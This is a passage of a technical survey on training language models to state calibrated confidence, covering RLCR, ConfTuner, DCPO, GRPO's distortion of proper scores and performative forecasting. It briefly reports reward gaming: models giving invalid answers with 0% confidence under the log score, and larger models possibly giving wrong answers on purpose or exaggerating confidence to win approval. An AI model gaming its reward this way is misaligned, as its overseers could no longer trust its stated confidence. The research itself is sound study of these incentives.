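A model's confidence can also help it combine several attempts at a question. Suppose a model answers five times, giving 1911 three times with 30% confidence and 1912 twice with 80%. A majority vote picks 1911, but if each vote is weighted by its confidence, 1912 wins by 1.6 to 0.9. Damani and colleagues tested this on seven sets of questions with the model trained on HotpotQA. Weighted voting gave higher average accuracy than a plain majority vote, picking the single most confident answer, or two methods based on generation probabilities.

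They also had the model write several analyses of the same answer and averaged the confidence it stated after each. This improved the Brier score only a little, because the model usually stated about the same confidence every time.

The model trained on confidence scores was not always consistent in its confidence across different answers. If a question has only one right answer, the model's confidence in all its different answers should add up to no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, meaning that the model had stated high confidence in contradictory answers. The totals for the model rewarded only for correct answers were further above 1.

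### Training only the confidence

RLCR changes the answers and the confidence together. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained only the confidence. The model first answers a question, and training then treats that answer as fixed while adjusting how the model generates its confidence. Deliberately giving a bad answer brings no extra reward, so the researchers could use the log score without a separate reward for correctness. They clipped probabilities at 0.001 and had the model state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10.

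Five models were trained on TriviaQA without supporting documents, and each was compared with a probe, a small trained neural network that read the model's internal activity.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Probe ECE | AUROC before | AUROC after | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
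| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The probe had a lower ECE than the trained stated confidence for all five models, though the difference for Llama 3 was less than 0.01. The stated confidence had a higher AUROC for four of the five. These comparisons are not exact, because the probe's prompt asked for the answer alone, which changed the answers. Qwen2.5 3B was right 25% of the time with that prompt and 42% with the other.

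Llama 3's results on unfamiliar questions were mixed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, training lowered ECE from 0.45 to 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the probe. On CommonsenseQA, ECE barely changed (0.28 before training, 0.29 after), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

*Rewarding Doubt* is clear evidence that a model can learn to state its chance of being right without changing how it answers. It is weaker evidence of how a confidence score affects accuracy. Llama 3's accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%, but the design left the answers out of the reward, which made that result likely. The models also don't reason at length before answering, so the experiments don't test whether a confidence score can counteract the overconfidence that long reasoning may cause.

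Reinforcement learning is not necessary for this kind of training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used ordinary supervised training instead. After the model has answered, the method reads the probability π(*i*) that the network gives to each whole percentage *i* it could write next. It then minimises

Σ π(*i*) · (*i*/100 − *c*)²,

where the sum runs from 0 to 100, and *c* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the average Brier penalty over all the percentages the model might have written. Reinforcement learning would estimate the same quantity by sampling a few percentages and scoring each one, whereas ConfTuner computes it exactly. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to the true success probability.

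ConfTuner needs little data or computing power. Li and colleagues used 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one answer each, and training took about four minutes on four graphics processors. Each training run in *Rewarding Doubt* took seven days on one processor of the same type. The table gives ConfTuner's results, including averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE before | After | Average ECE before | After | Average AUROC before | After |
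|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The method worked very well for Llama and much less well for Qwen, whose stated confidence on HotpotQA still averaged about 70%, though only 29% of its answers were right. Accuracy mostly changed little, but on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, it fell by three to six points in all three models. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on grade-school mathematics instead of HotpotQA, it was less well calibrated on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.23 rather than 0.04.

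### Later variations

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state its confidence in its answer, *q*, and its confidence in the reasoning behind it, *r*. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a multiple of (*q* − *r*)² when the answer is right, or minus a multiple of *r*² when it is wrong. The table compares the methods after training on mathematics, with accuracy followed by ECE in each cell. The Llama model is a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

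| Model and test | Binary reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 56.9% / 0.40 | 54.8% / 0.22 | 56.5% / 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unfamiliar | 47.6% / 0.50 | 46.0% / 0.20 | 47.3% / 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 66.6% / 0.32 | 66.0% / 0.16 | 66.1% / 0.15 |
| Qwen3 8B, unfamiliar | 47.2% / 0.48 | 51.0% / 0.22 | 51.6% / 0.17 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 59.5% / 0.35 | 52.1% / 0.29 | 56.7% / 0.25 |
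| Llama 8B, unfamiliar | 40.5% / 0.53 | 42.1% / 0.28 | 43.3% / 0.19 |

Lee and Lee ran RLCR separately and confirmed that it improves calibration. But it also lowered mathematics accuracy by about seven points for Llama and two for Qwen2.5, compared with 0.2 points in Damani and colleagues' own experiment. The two-point drop could be chance, since the mathematics average includes competitions with only 30 problems, but the seven-point drop is harder to explain that way.

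RL-ARC's full reward is not proper. If both multiples are λ, the best *r* for a given *q* is *pq*, and the best *q* is then

*p* / [1 + λ*p*(1 − *p*)].

With λ = 1 and a success probability of 50%, a model's expected reward is highest when it states 40%. This push towards lower numbers would reduce ECE in any model that is still overconfident, but it doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Lee and Lee also tested each extra term alone, which leaves the truthful *q* optimal. With only the penalty for wrong answers, Qwen2.5's ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.15, slightly lower than with both terms. With only the term for right answers, it was 0.21, about the same as RLCR's 0.20. The benefit therefore seems to come from lowering *r* on wrong answers, perhaps because a model that has learned to write a low number for its reasoning tends to write a low one for its answer too.

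In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to questions with several plausible answers. Their version of Qwen3 8B gives three different answers in one response, each with a confidence score. The reward is one point for each correct answer, minus the average squared error of the confidence scores. The table shows the ECE of the first answer listed.

| Questions | Binary reward, one answer | RLCR, one answer | RLCR, three answers |
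|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with evidence removed | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

On HotpotQA, asking for three answers made calibration worse. The model tended to give the answers confidences that added up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Lower confidences would have earned a higher reward, but the model rarely tried them, so training didn't correct the problem. Compared with ordinary RLCR, the first answer was right less often for diagnoses (43% compared with 55%) but more often for programming (48% compared with 27%).

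*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) measures confidence by how much several sampled answers agree, instead of having the model state it. One part of its reward is for correctness, and another encourages answers to agree in meaning when they are right but not when they are wrong. Measuring the model's confidence therefore requires sampling several answers, which takes more computation than reading one stated number.

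*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) mainly trains models to state confidence that matches their underlying confidence, which may differ from their actual accuracy. The reward also includes terms for correctness and ordinary calibration, which matches stated confidence to accuracy, because improving one kind of match can worsen the other. A later step turns the confidence scores into phrases such as "fairly sure", so a developer can change the wording without repeating the reinforcement learning.

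### What produces the improvement?

Unlike ordinary training, RLCR scores the model's confidence and has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues tested each trained model with and without the analysis.

| Training | Analysis at test time | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar ECE | Tokens per HotpotQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
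| Binary reward | no | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Binary reward | yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR | no | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The reward made much more difference than the analysis. But the researchers removed the analysis only at test time, from a model that had written one in every training response, so they did not measure how RLCR would perform if the model had never learned to write one. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's advantage over the log-score classifier seems to depend on the analysis, because without it RLCR's ECE is 0.26, slightly worse than the classifier's 0.24.

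To test whether the analyses contain useful information, Damani and colleagues trained further classifiers on the responses, with the stated confidence removed. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted correctness better from RLCR's responses than from the binary-trained model's. At 7 billion parameters there was little difference, which suggests that a larger classifier can find the same signs of error in the solution itself.

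The choice of scoring rule had a smaller effect. RLCR with the log score reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, and it matched the Brier score's ECE on unfamiliar questions. The log score's known weakness appeared in an artificial task, where the model guessed the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the log score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, whereas with the Brier score it was right 34% of the time. Tan and colleagues later found the same behaviour on ordinary questions.

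Scoring a model's stated confidence improved calibration more than rewarding abstention did. The researchers trained another model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, then told it not to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31. Under this reward, a model only needs to judge whether its chance of being right is above 50%, so it has no reason to learn the difference between 60% and 90%.

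Evidence that answers and confidence should be trained together is weaker. Damani and colleagues took their binary-trained model and trained only its analysis and confidence with the Brier score, much as in *Rewarding Doubt*. The resulting model matched RLCR's accuracy of 62.0%, but its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69. They suggest that learning both at once may help, but also that a model already trained with the binary reward may be a poor starting point. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Joint training is not always necessary, at least for short factual answers, since *Rewarding Doubt* reached an AUROC of 0.86 or more without it.

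Some of the improvement may come just from showing a model which of its answers were right. In *ConfTuner*, Li and colleagues compared their method with a linear classifier that used the same data and loss but left the rest of the model unchanged. When the classifier started from the model's own output weights, its average ECE was 0.13 and its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.11 and 0.67 for ConfTuner. So much of the information was already in the model's internal activity, and training mostly taught it to put that information into words.

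None of these experiments isolates the effect of model size. All the trained models have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the differences between model families are as large as any trend with size. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect similar results from larger models but lacked the computing power to check. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may be more likely to exploit a reward based only on calibration by giving wrong answers on purpose.

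The studies also contain no training result for a frontier model, either from the researchers' own work or from a system card, the technical report a developer publishes with a new model. Some commercial models have low hallucination rates, but the rates alone don't show which reward produced them. In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to state confidence in answers written by GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2024. Llama's average ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers.

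## Why can a proper reward still train miscalibrated confidence?

A strictly proper reward guarantees only that the truthful report has the highest expected reward. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), for example, proves that a model at the global maximum of a Brier reward always states the true probability. But training moves toward that maximum in small steps, each based on an estimate from a few sampled responses. Random errors in these estimates tend to cancel out over many steps, but errors that always point the same way add up and can lead a model away from the truthful report.

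### How GRPO distorts a proper score

GRPO usually turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The division can cancel part of the penalty for overconfidence, just as it can cancel the size of an abstention penalty. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) worked out in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* how this happens when a model forecasts partly random events, such as the results of laboratory experiments.

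Let *p* be the probability that an event happens and *q* a model's forecast. The model samples a group of *G* forecasts, which all face the same outcome. If the event happens, the forecasts' scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. If it doesn't, they have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. When GRPO only subtracts the group average, the expected advantage of a forecast *q* is

((*G* − 1)/*G*) · [*p*(*S*(*q*, 1) − μ₁) + (1 − *p*)(*S*(*q*, 0) − μ₀)].

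The bracket is the amount by which *q* beats the model's average forecast in expected score. The factor in front is slightly below 1 and changes only the size of the update, so the truthful forecast still has the highest advantage. When GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the expected advantage is approximately

*p*(*S*(*q*, 1) − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − *p*)(*S*(*q*, 0) − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The two outcomes now have different divisors. When most forecasts are above 0.5, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, because proper scores change faster with the forecast when the less expected outcome occurs. A model pays for overconfidence in an event only when the event fails to happen, and that is the term with the larger divisor. The penalty for overconfidence therefore shrinks.

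Suppose a group contains two forecasts, 0.65 and 0.75, for an event with a 70% chance. Both miss by 0.05, so their expected Brier scores are equal. The 0.75 forecast scores 0.06 more than the other if the event happens and 0.14 less if it doesn't, and these differences balance on average because 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14. But dividing by the group's standard deviation turns each advantage into +1 or −1. The 0.75 forecast then has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so training favours it. In effect, the division turns the Brier score into the linear score, under which the best report is always 0 or 1.

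Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this analysis to events with any number of outcomes in *ALPHABET*. They proved that, in large groups, the division has the same effect on an update as replacing the true probabilities with distorted ones. The distorted probabilities are the true ones, each divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then rescaled to add up to 1.

For a yes-or-no event with forecasts clustered closely around *q*, the distorted odds are the true odds multiplied by the forecast odds. This holds for any smooth, strictly proper score, so switching from Brier to log would not help. Suppose the true chance is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, and the model forecasts it truthfully. The update then pushes the forecast towards odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. Once the model forecasts 84%, the update pushes it towards about 93%, and so on towards certainty. For events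 with less than a 50% chance, the forecasts move towards 0 instead.

### Tests with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on synthetic data, with 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of "yes", drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model was just a table that learned which of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99, to give for each category. They then trained a language model, Qwen3 4B, to predict whether turning down a particular gene in human cells would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Both tests used the log score. For comparison, they also used PPO and RLOO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses and does not divide by the standard deviation.

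| Algorithm | Synthetic ECE | Synthetic AUROC | Gene ECE | Gene AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the synthetic test, ordinary GRPO moved every forecast to 0.01 or 0.99, as the theory predicts. One would expect this to produce the ECE of 0.24. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the more likely answer is right 75% of the time on average, which is 24 points below 99%. Accuracy was the same with every algorithm because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration.

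The gene test slightly exaggerates the practical harm. For the other three algorithms, Bereket and Leskovec chose the point in training with the best reward on separate validation questions. They evaluated ordinary GRPO at that same late point to see where it would end up, although its validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. A developer who stopped training early would have had a less overconfident model.

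In October 2026, Ye and colleagues tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. They trained it to forecast events from Polymarket, a prediction market, by searching an archive of news articles published before each forecast date. Many questions had several possible outcomes. They trained the model separately with a Brier reward and a log reward, each with and without the division, and kept everything else the same. The Brier penalty below adds up the squared errors for all outcomes. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

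| Reward | Division | Brier penalty | Log score | Invalid forecasts (of 3,188) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The division made both scores worse under both rewards. With the log reward, the model's penalty ended up higher than before training (0.731) and slightly higher than the penalty for giving every outcome the same probability (0.771). The log reward also gives the cleaner comparison, because invalid forecasts receive the worst possible score and account for roughly half of the gap between the two runs with the Brier reward.

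To find out what kind of error the division caused, Ye and colleagues took only the forecasts that were valid in both runs and split their Brier penalty into its standard parts. Most of the increase came from miscalibration (the reliability term) rather than poorer discrimination (the resolution term). The forecasts had become too sharp. How often the model's top choice was right did not differ significantly between the runs under either reward. Ye and colleagues' confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs. However, chance is an unlikely explanation because the same pattern appeared under both rewards and in Bereket and Leskovec's much smaller models.

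When an event has more than two outcomes, the division can sharpen a forecast into overconfidence, flatten it, or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on how the scores vary under each outcome. Ye and colleagues show that it sharpens the forecast when scores vary more under the less likely outcomes.

The same bias could affect a model's confidence in its answers to ordinary questions, although neither study tested this. If all eight responses to a question give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, just as all forecasts of one event are scored against the same outcome. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, their rewards are divided by the same number, so the distortion should be smaller. Damani and colleagues avoided the problem in RLCR by leaving out the division.

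Subtracting the group average is harmless only if a response's reward does not depend on the other responses in its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that otherwise GRPO also favours responses that lower the rewards of the rest of the group. KARL's reward does depend on the group, because a single right answer changes the reward for abstaining from +1 to −1. GRPO would therefore reinforce right answers slightly more than their own reward warrants.

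### When the confidence is the model's own probability

Some models answer multiple-choice questions without writing any text. They read a message and a list of options, such as "spam" and "not spam", and output a probability for each option. The model's confidence in an option is the probability that it would choose that option, so a single number controls both the answer and the confidence.

Suppose training samples an option *a* with the model's own probability π(*a*), and let *c*(*a*) be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, show what happens when the reward is *c*(*a*) − π(*a*). Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the average update is

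Σ π(*a*) · [*c*(*a*) − π(*a*)] · ∇log π(*a*) = Σ [*c*(*a*) − π(*a*)] · ∇π(*a*) = −½ ∇ Σ [π(*a*) − *c*(*a*)]².

The first step holds because π(*a*) · ∇log π(*a*) equals ∇π(*a*). The last expression is half the gradient of the Brier reward, so training moves the model towards truthful probabilities. If 1912 has a 40% chance of being the right year and the model gives it 60%, choosing 1912 gets an average reward of −0.20, so training lowers its probability.

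If the reward is *c*(*a*) alone, the average update is Σ *c*(*a*) · ∇π(*a*), the gradient of accuracy. Training then pushes all the probability onto the most likely option, as it does with the binary correctness reward. Subtracting π(*a*) from the reward prevents this by reducing the reward for a correct answer as the probability the model assigns to it increases.

Truthful probabilities do not have the highest expected reward here. With two options whose true chances are 80% and 20%, a truthful model earns 0 on average, while a model that gives them 65% and 35% earns 0.045. Training still moves towards the truthful 80%, because the update treats the subtracted π(*a*) as a fixed number, although it changes with the parameters. The reverse can happen with GRPO, whose division can make a proper reward train miscalibrated confidence.

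Antunes and colleagues recommend this kind of reinforcement learning only when the right option is unknown and the developer sees only the result of the chosen option. For example, sending a document to one office reveals whether that office was right, but if it was wrong, not which office was right. If the right option is known, a developer can compute the Brier gradient directly, without the noise from sampling. In *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026), a model trained mostly by reinforcement learning with a reward of this kind reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for ordinary supervised training.

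Dividing by a standard deviation can cause a different problem when training combines two objectives. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) describes a model trained with a supervised loss and a proper score, where the score applies to predictions with random noise added. As the noise falls from 0.4 to 0.1 during training, the differences in reward shrink, but the division scales them back up. The reward's influence therefore grows roughly fourfold relative to the supervised loss, although both objectives still favour truthful probabilities.

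### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) propose a more general problem. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the update that would most improve its accuracy works against the one that would most improve its calibration. They assume that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so making right answers more common raises the model's average confidence, but an overconfident model's average confidence needs to fall. If they are right, a reward that combines accuracy and calibration, as RLCR's does, would have to trade some of one for the other.

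However, the proof leaves out part of the calibration gradient, because it covers only the change in confidence, and calibration also depends on accuracy. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.93 in right answers and 0.88 in wrong ones, or 0.90 overall. If training raises its accuracy to 50% without changing its confidence in each kind of answer, its average confidence rises to 0.905, but the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.405. Average confidence can never rise faster than accuracy in this way, because confidence in right and wrong answers can differ by at most 1. By this simple measure of calibration, better accuracy makes an overconfident model better calibrated.

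Another reason RLCR can still reduce accuracy is that its incentive to find a better answer is weak on hard problems, where every answer is unlikely to be right.

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues reward the two parts of each response separately. In their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens depends only on correctness, and the advantage for the tokens that state the confidence *q* depends only on a confidence reward. That reward is −|*q* − *T*|, where *T* is the average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct answers in its group. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen3 8B, with every model stating its confidence.

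| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.13 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.26 |
| DCPO, target is own correctness | 58.7% | 0.14 |
| DCPO, target is group accuracy | 60.5% | 0.21 |

DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is accuracy, since their calibration errors are almost equal. Much of the accuracy gap comes from small tests, including two competitions with 30 problems each. On MATH-500, the largest test, both methods reached 90.2% accuracy and an ECE of about 0.05. The prompt also matters. The model trained only for correctness scored 60.4% when the prompt did not ask for its confidence.

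Results from other models and tasks also support DCPO. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 36.5% with DCPO, 36.3% with the correctness reward and 28.8% with RLCR. On three programming tests, Qwen3 8B averaged 51% with DCPO and 48% with RLCR, and the calibration errors were again similar. Separate rewards therefore seem to protect accuracy, though the proof doesn't show why.

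### A useful reward that is not proper

DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, although Ma and colleagues' supporting theorem assumes a strictly proper one. The reward penalises absolute error, so the best report is the median of the target, not its mean. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to a question are right and it cannot tell which ones. If the group accuracy is also 70%, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Most answers are right, so the best report is 0.85. With groups of eight, whose accuracy varies by chance, the best report is about 0.81, which is still too high. On a question where most answers are wrong, the best report is too low.

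The two variants at the bottom of the table differ even more in theory. When the target is the response's own correctness, the reward is the linear score minus 1, and the best report is always 0 or 1. When the target is the group accuracy, the best report is close to the true average for the question, but it is the same for right and wrong answers. The first variant still had the lower ECE, 0.14 compared with 0.21. Reporting extremes adds little calibration error when a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Training also lasted only about 120 steps, so it may have ended well before the model reached the best report. DCPO's stated confidences were spread fairly evenly, while RLCR's bunched at the extremes, which is the opposite of what the two rewards favour. If Ma and colleagues' version of RLCR kept GRPO's division, that could explain the bunching.

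These results are good evidence for separate rewards, but not for the absolute error, because the comparison with RLCR changes both. A developer could keep the separate rewards and replace the absolute error with −(*q* − *T*)². In the example, the average target is 0.7, so the best report would also be 0.7. If the response's own correctness were the only target, this reward would be the ordinary Brier score. *Rewarding Doubt* had already shown that a proper score can work well when training affects only the confidence.

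## Is truth-telling still optimal when the report has other effects?

The proof that a strictly proper score favours the truth assumes that the forecaster gains nothing from the report except its score, and that the report does not change the probability it describes. Either assumption can fail once someone acts on the number. The first can fail when a user lets a coding assistant proceed only if it states high confidence, and the second when a forecast of a bank run helps to cause one.

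### When confidence earns something besides its score

Suppose a model receives the Brier reward and also gains *w* for each unit of confidence it states, perhaps because the people who rate its answers like it to sound sure. Its expected reward is

−(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) + *wq*.

The slope in *q* is −2(*q* − *p*) + *w*, which is zero at *q* = *p* + *w*/2. With *w* = 0.2, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating 80%. A reader who knew *w* could subtract the extra 10 points from any report below 100%, but a report of 100% could mean any success probability from 90% upwards. Giving the Brier reward a weight *k* above 1 reduces the exaggeration to *w*/(2*k*), but if training also rewards correct answers, such a weight can make giving up the better choice on hard questions.

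The extra benefit may come from approval, as with the coding assistant. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that a strictly proper score stops being strictly proper once a model also gains from approval that depends on its stated confidence.

Economists and computer scientists had already studied a related problem, in which the forecast determines a decision. Suppose a company asks a forecaster how likely each of two projects is to succeed, starts the likelier one, and rewards the forecaster with the Brier score for that project alone. Project A has a 50% chance and project B a 25% chance. If the forecaster is truthful, the company starts A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for A and a truthful 25% for B, the company starts B and the expected score rises to −0.19. The false forecast for A is never tested because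 the company doesn't start A. Othman and Sandholm, who devised a version of this example, proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve the problem if the company always picks the project with the best forecast.

One solution is to choose partly at random. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that truthful forecasts for every option are strictly best only if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. The company must also adjust the payments. If it starts B only 10% of the time, it multiplies B's score by ten when it does, so that each forecast counts equally on average. The drawback is that the company must sometimes start a project it believes to be worse.

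Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, instead assume that the decision maker always follows the expert's recommendation, and ask what else the expert can be made to reveal. They prove that the payment can strictly reward a truthful report of the recommended option's expected value to the decision maker, but of nothing else about its outcome. Rewarding accuracy about anything more would make the expert favour options with predictable outcomes over good ones. The payments that work amount to selling the expert shares in the recommended project at rising prices. The expert reveals the project's expected value by buying until the price reaches what a share is worth, and owning shares gives the expert a reason to recommend the best project.

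RLCR has this form. A right answer earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one earns −*q*², as if the model had paid *q*² for 2*q* shares that each pay 1 when the answer is right. The price of one more share is *q*, so the model maximizes its expected reward by buying until *q* = *p*. Holding shares also gives the model a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

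In these examples the forecaster influences which project the company starts but not how likely each project is to succeed. But a published forecast of a bank run can change the probability of the run. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. Let *f*(*q*) be the forecaster's credence that the event will happen, once it has reported *q*. A fixed point is a report for which *f*(*q*) = *q*, so it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Oesterheld and colleagues use this as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on such a report.

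Suppose that each extra 10 percentage points in a forecast of a bank run make the run 3 points more likely:

*f*(*q*) = 0.7 + 0.3(*q* − 0.7).

The only fixed point is 0.7. With the Brier reward, the expected score of a report is −[*q* − *f*(*q*)]² − *f*(*q*)[1 − *f*(*q*)]. The first term penalizes inaccuracy, and the second is the loss from the outcome's uncertainty.

| Report *q* | Credence *f*(*q*) | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected reward |
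|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.640 | 0.020 | 0.230 | −0.250 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 | −0.210 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.011 | 0.190 | −0.201 |
| 1.00 | 0.790 | 0.044 | 0.166 | −0.210 |

The best report is 0.85, although the forecaster then believes that the chance of a run is only 74.5%. To see why, write *d* for *q* − 0.7. The expected reward simplifies to

−0.21 + 0.12*d* − 0.40*d*²,

which is highest at *d* = 0.15. Exaggerating by a small amount costs very little accuracy, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. But it immediately makes the run more likely and therefore easier to predict. When the forecast does not affect the outcome, the uncertainty term is a constant and the forecaster can do nothing about it. Here the forecaster can reduce it, and the Brier reward pays for doing so. (A model that writes nonsense and states 0% exploits the same term, but by choosing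 its answer.)

The forecaster gains by moving the probability of the outcome away from 50%, so the direction of the error depends on how people react to the forecast. If forecasting a run calmed depositors, so that each extra 10 points in the forecast made a run 3 points less likely, the best report would be about 66%, below the fixed point, while the forecaster's credence in a run would be about 71%. If the fixed point in the original example were 80%, the best report would be 100%, although the actual chance of a run would be 86%.

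### How large the error can be

The worked example is not a special case. For any smooth proper score, with *G* again the expected score of a truthful forecaster, the slope of the expected reward is

*G*″(*q*)[*f*(*q*) − *q*] + *G*′(*q*)*f*′(*q*).

The first part pulls the report towards the forecaster's credence. The second is the incentive to shift the outcome's probability to a value at which a truthful forecaster would score better. The first part is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point can be the best report only if the second part is also zero there. That happens when the report has no influence at that point or when *G* is flat there, as it is for the Brier score at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if *f* is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. They also show that for any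 strictly proper score and any fixed point between 0 and 1, some mild influence makes a different report better.

Setting the slope to zero gives the size of the error:

*q* − *f*(*q*) = *f*′(*q*) · *G*′(*q*)/*G*″(*q*).

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is *f*′(*q*)(*q* − ½). In the example this is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, the gap between 0.85 and 0.745. Oesterheld and colleagues use this relation to derive a general upper bound that also covers events with many outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, if raising the forecast by one point never moves the probability by more than *L* points, the best report under the Brier score differs from the true probability by at most *L*/2. Under the log score the limit is about 0.22*L*. In the bank example, switching to the log score lowers the best report from 85% to about 79%, with a credence of 73%. The log score also keeps reports away from 0% and 100%,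 whereas the Brier score often makes one of these the best report even when the true probability is some distance from it.

To see how large such errors usually are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random cases in which a report linearly influences an event with five outcomes, and computed the best report under the Brier score. They abandoned 52 cases that took too long to solve. In the others, the Euclidean distance between the report and the resulting credence averaged 0.10, with the middle half of cases between 0.04 and 0.14. The report's distance from the fixed point averaged 0.15.

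The upper bound was loose in most of these cases, although it is exact for yes-or-no events when *L* is one half or less. The position of the fixed point predicted the error better than the strength of the influence did, because the forecaster had more to gain when the fixed point was far from an even spread of probability. The simulation shows that moderate influence can produce errors large enough to matter, but not how common such errors would be in practice, because random influences need not resemble how depositors or voters react.

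### A better score for two outcomes

The formula for the error suggests reducing it by choosing a score with a small *G*′/*G*″. If *G*(*q*) = e^(*Kq*), that ratio is 1/*K* everywhere, so the error is at most *L*/*K*. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential scores like this to prove that, for yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can make the error as small as desired.

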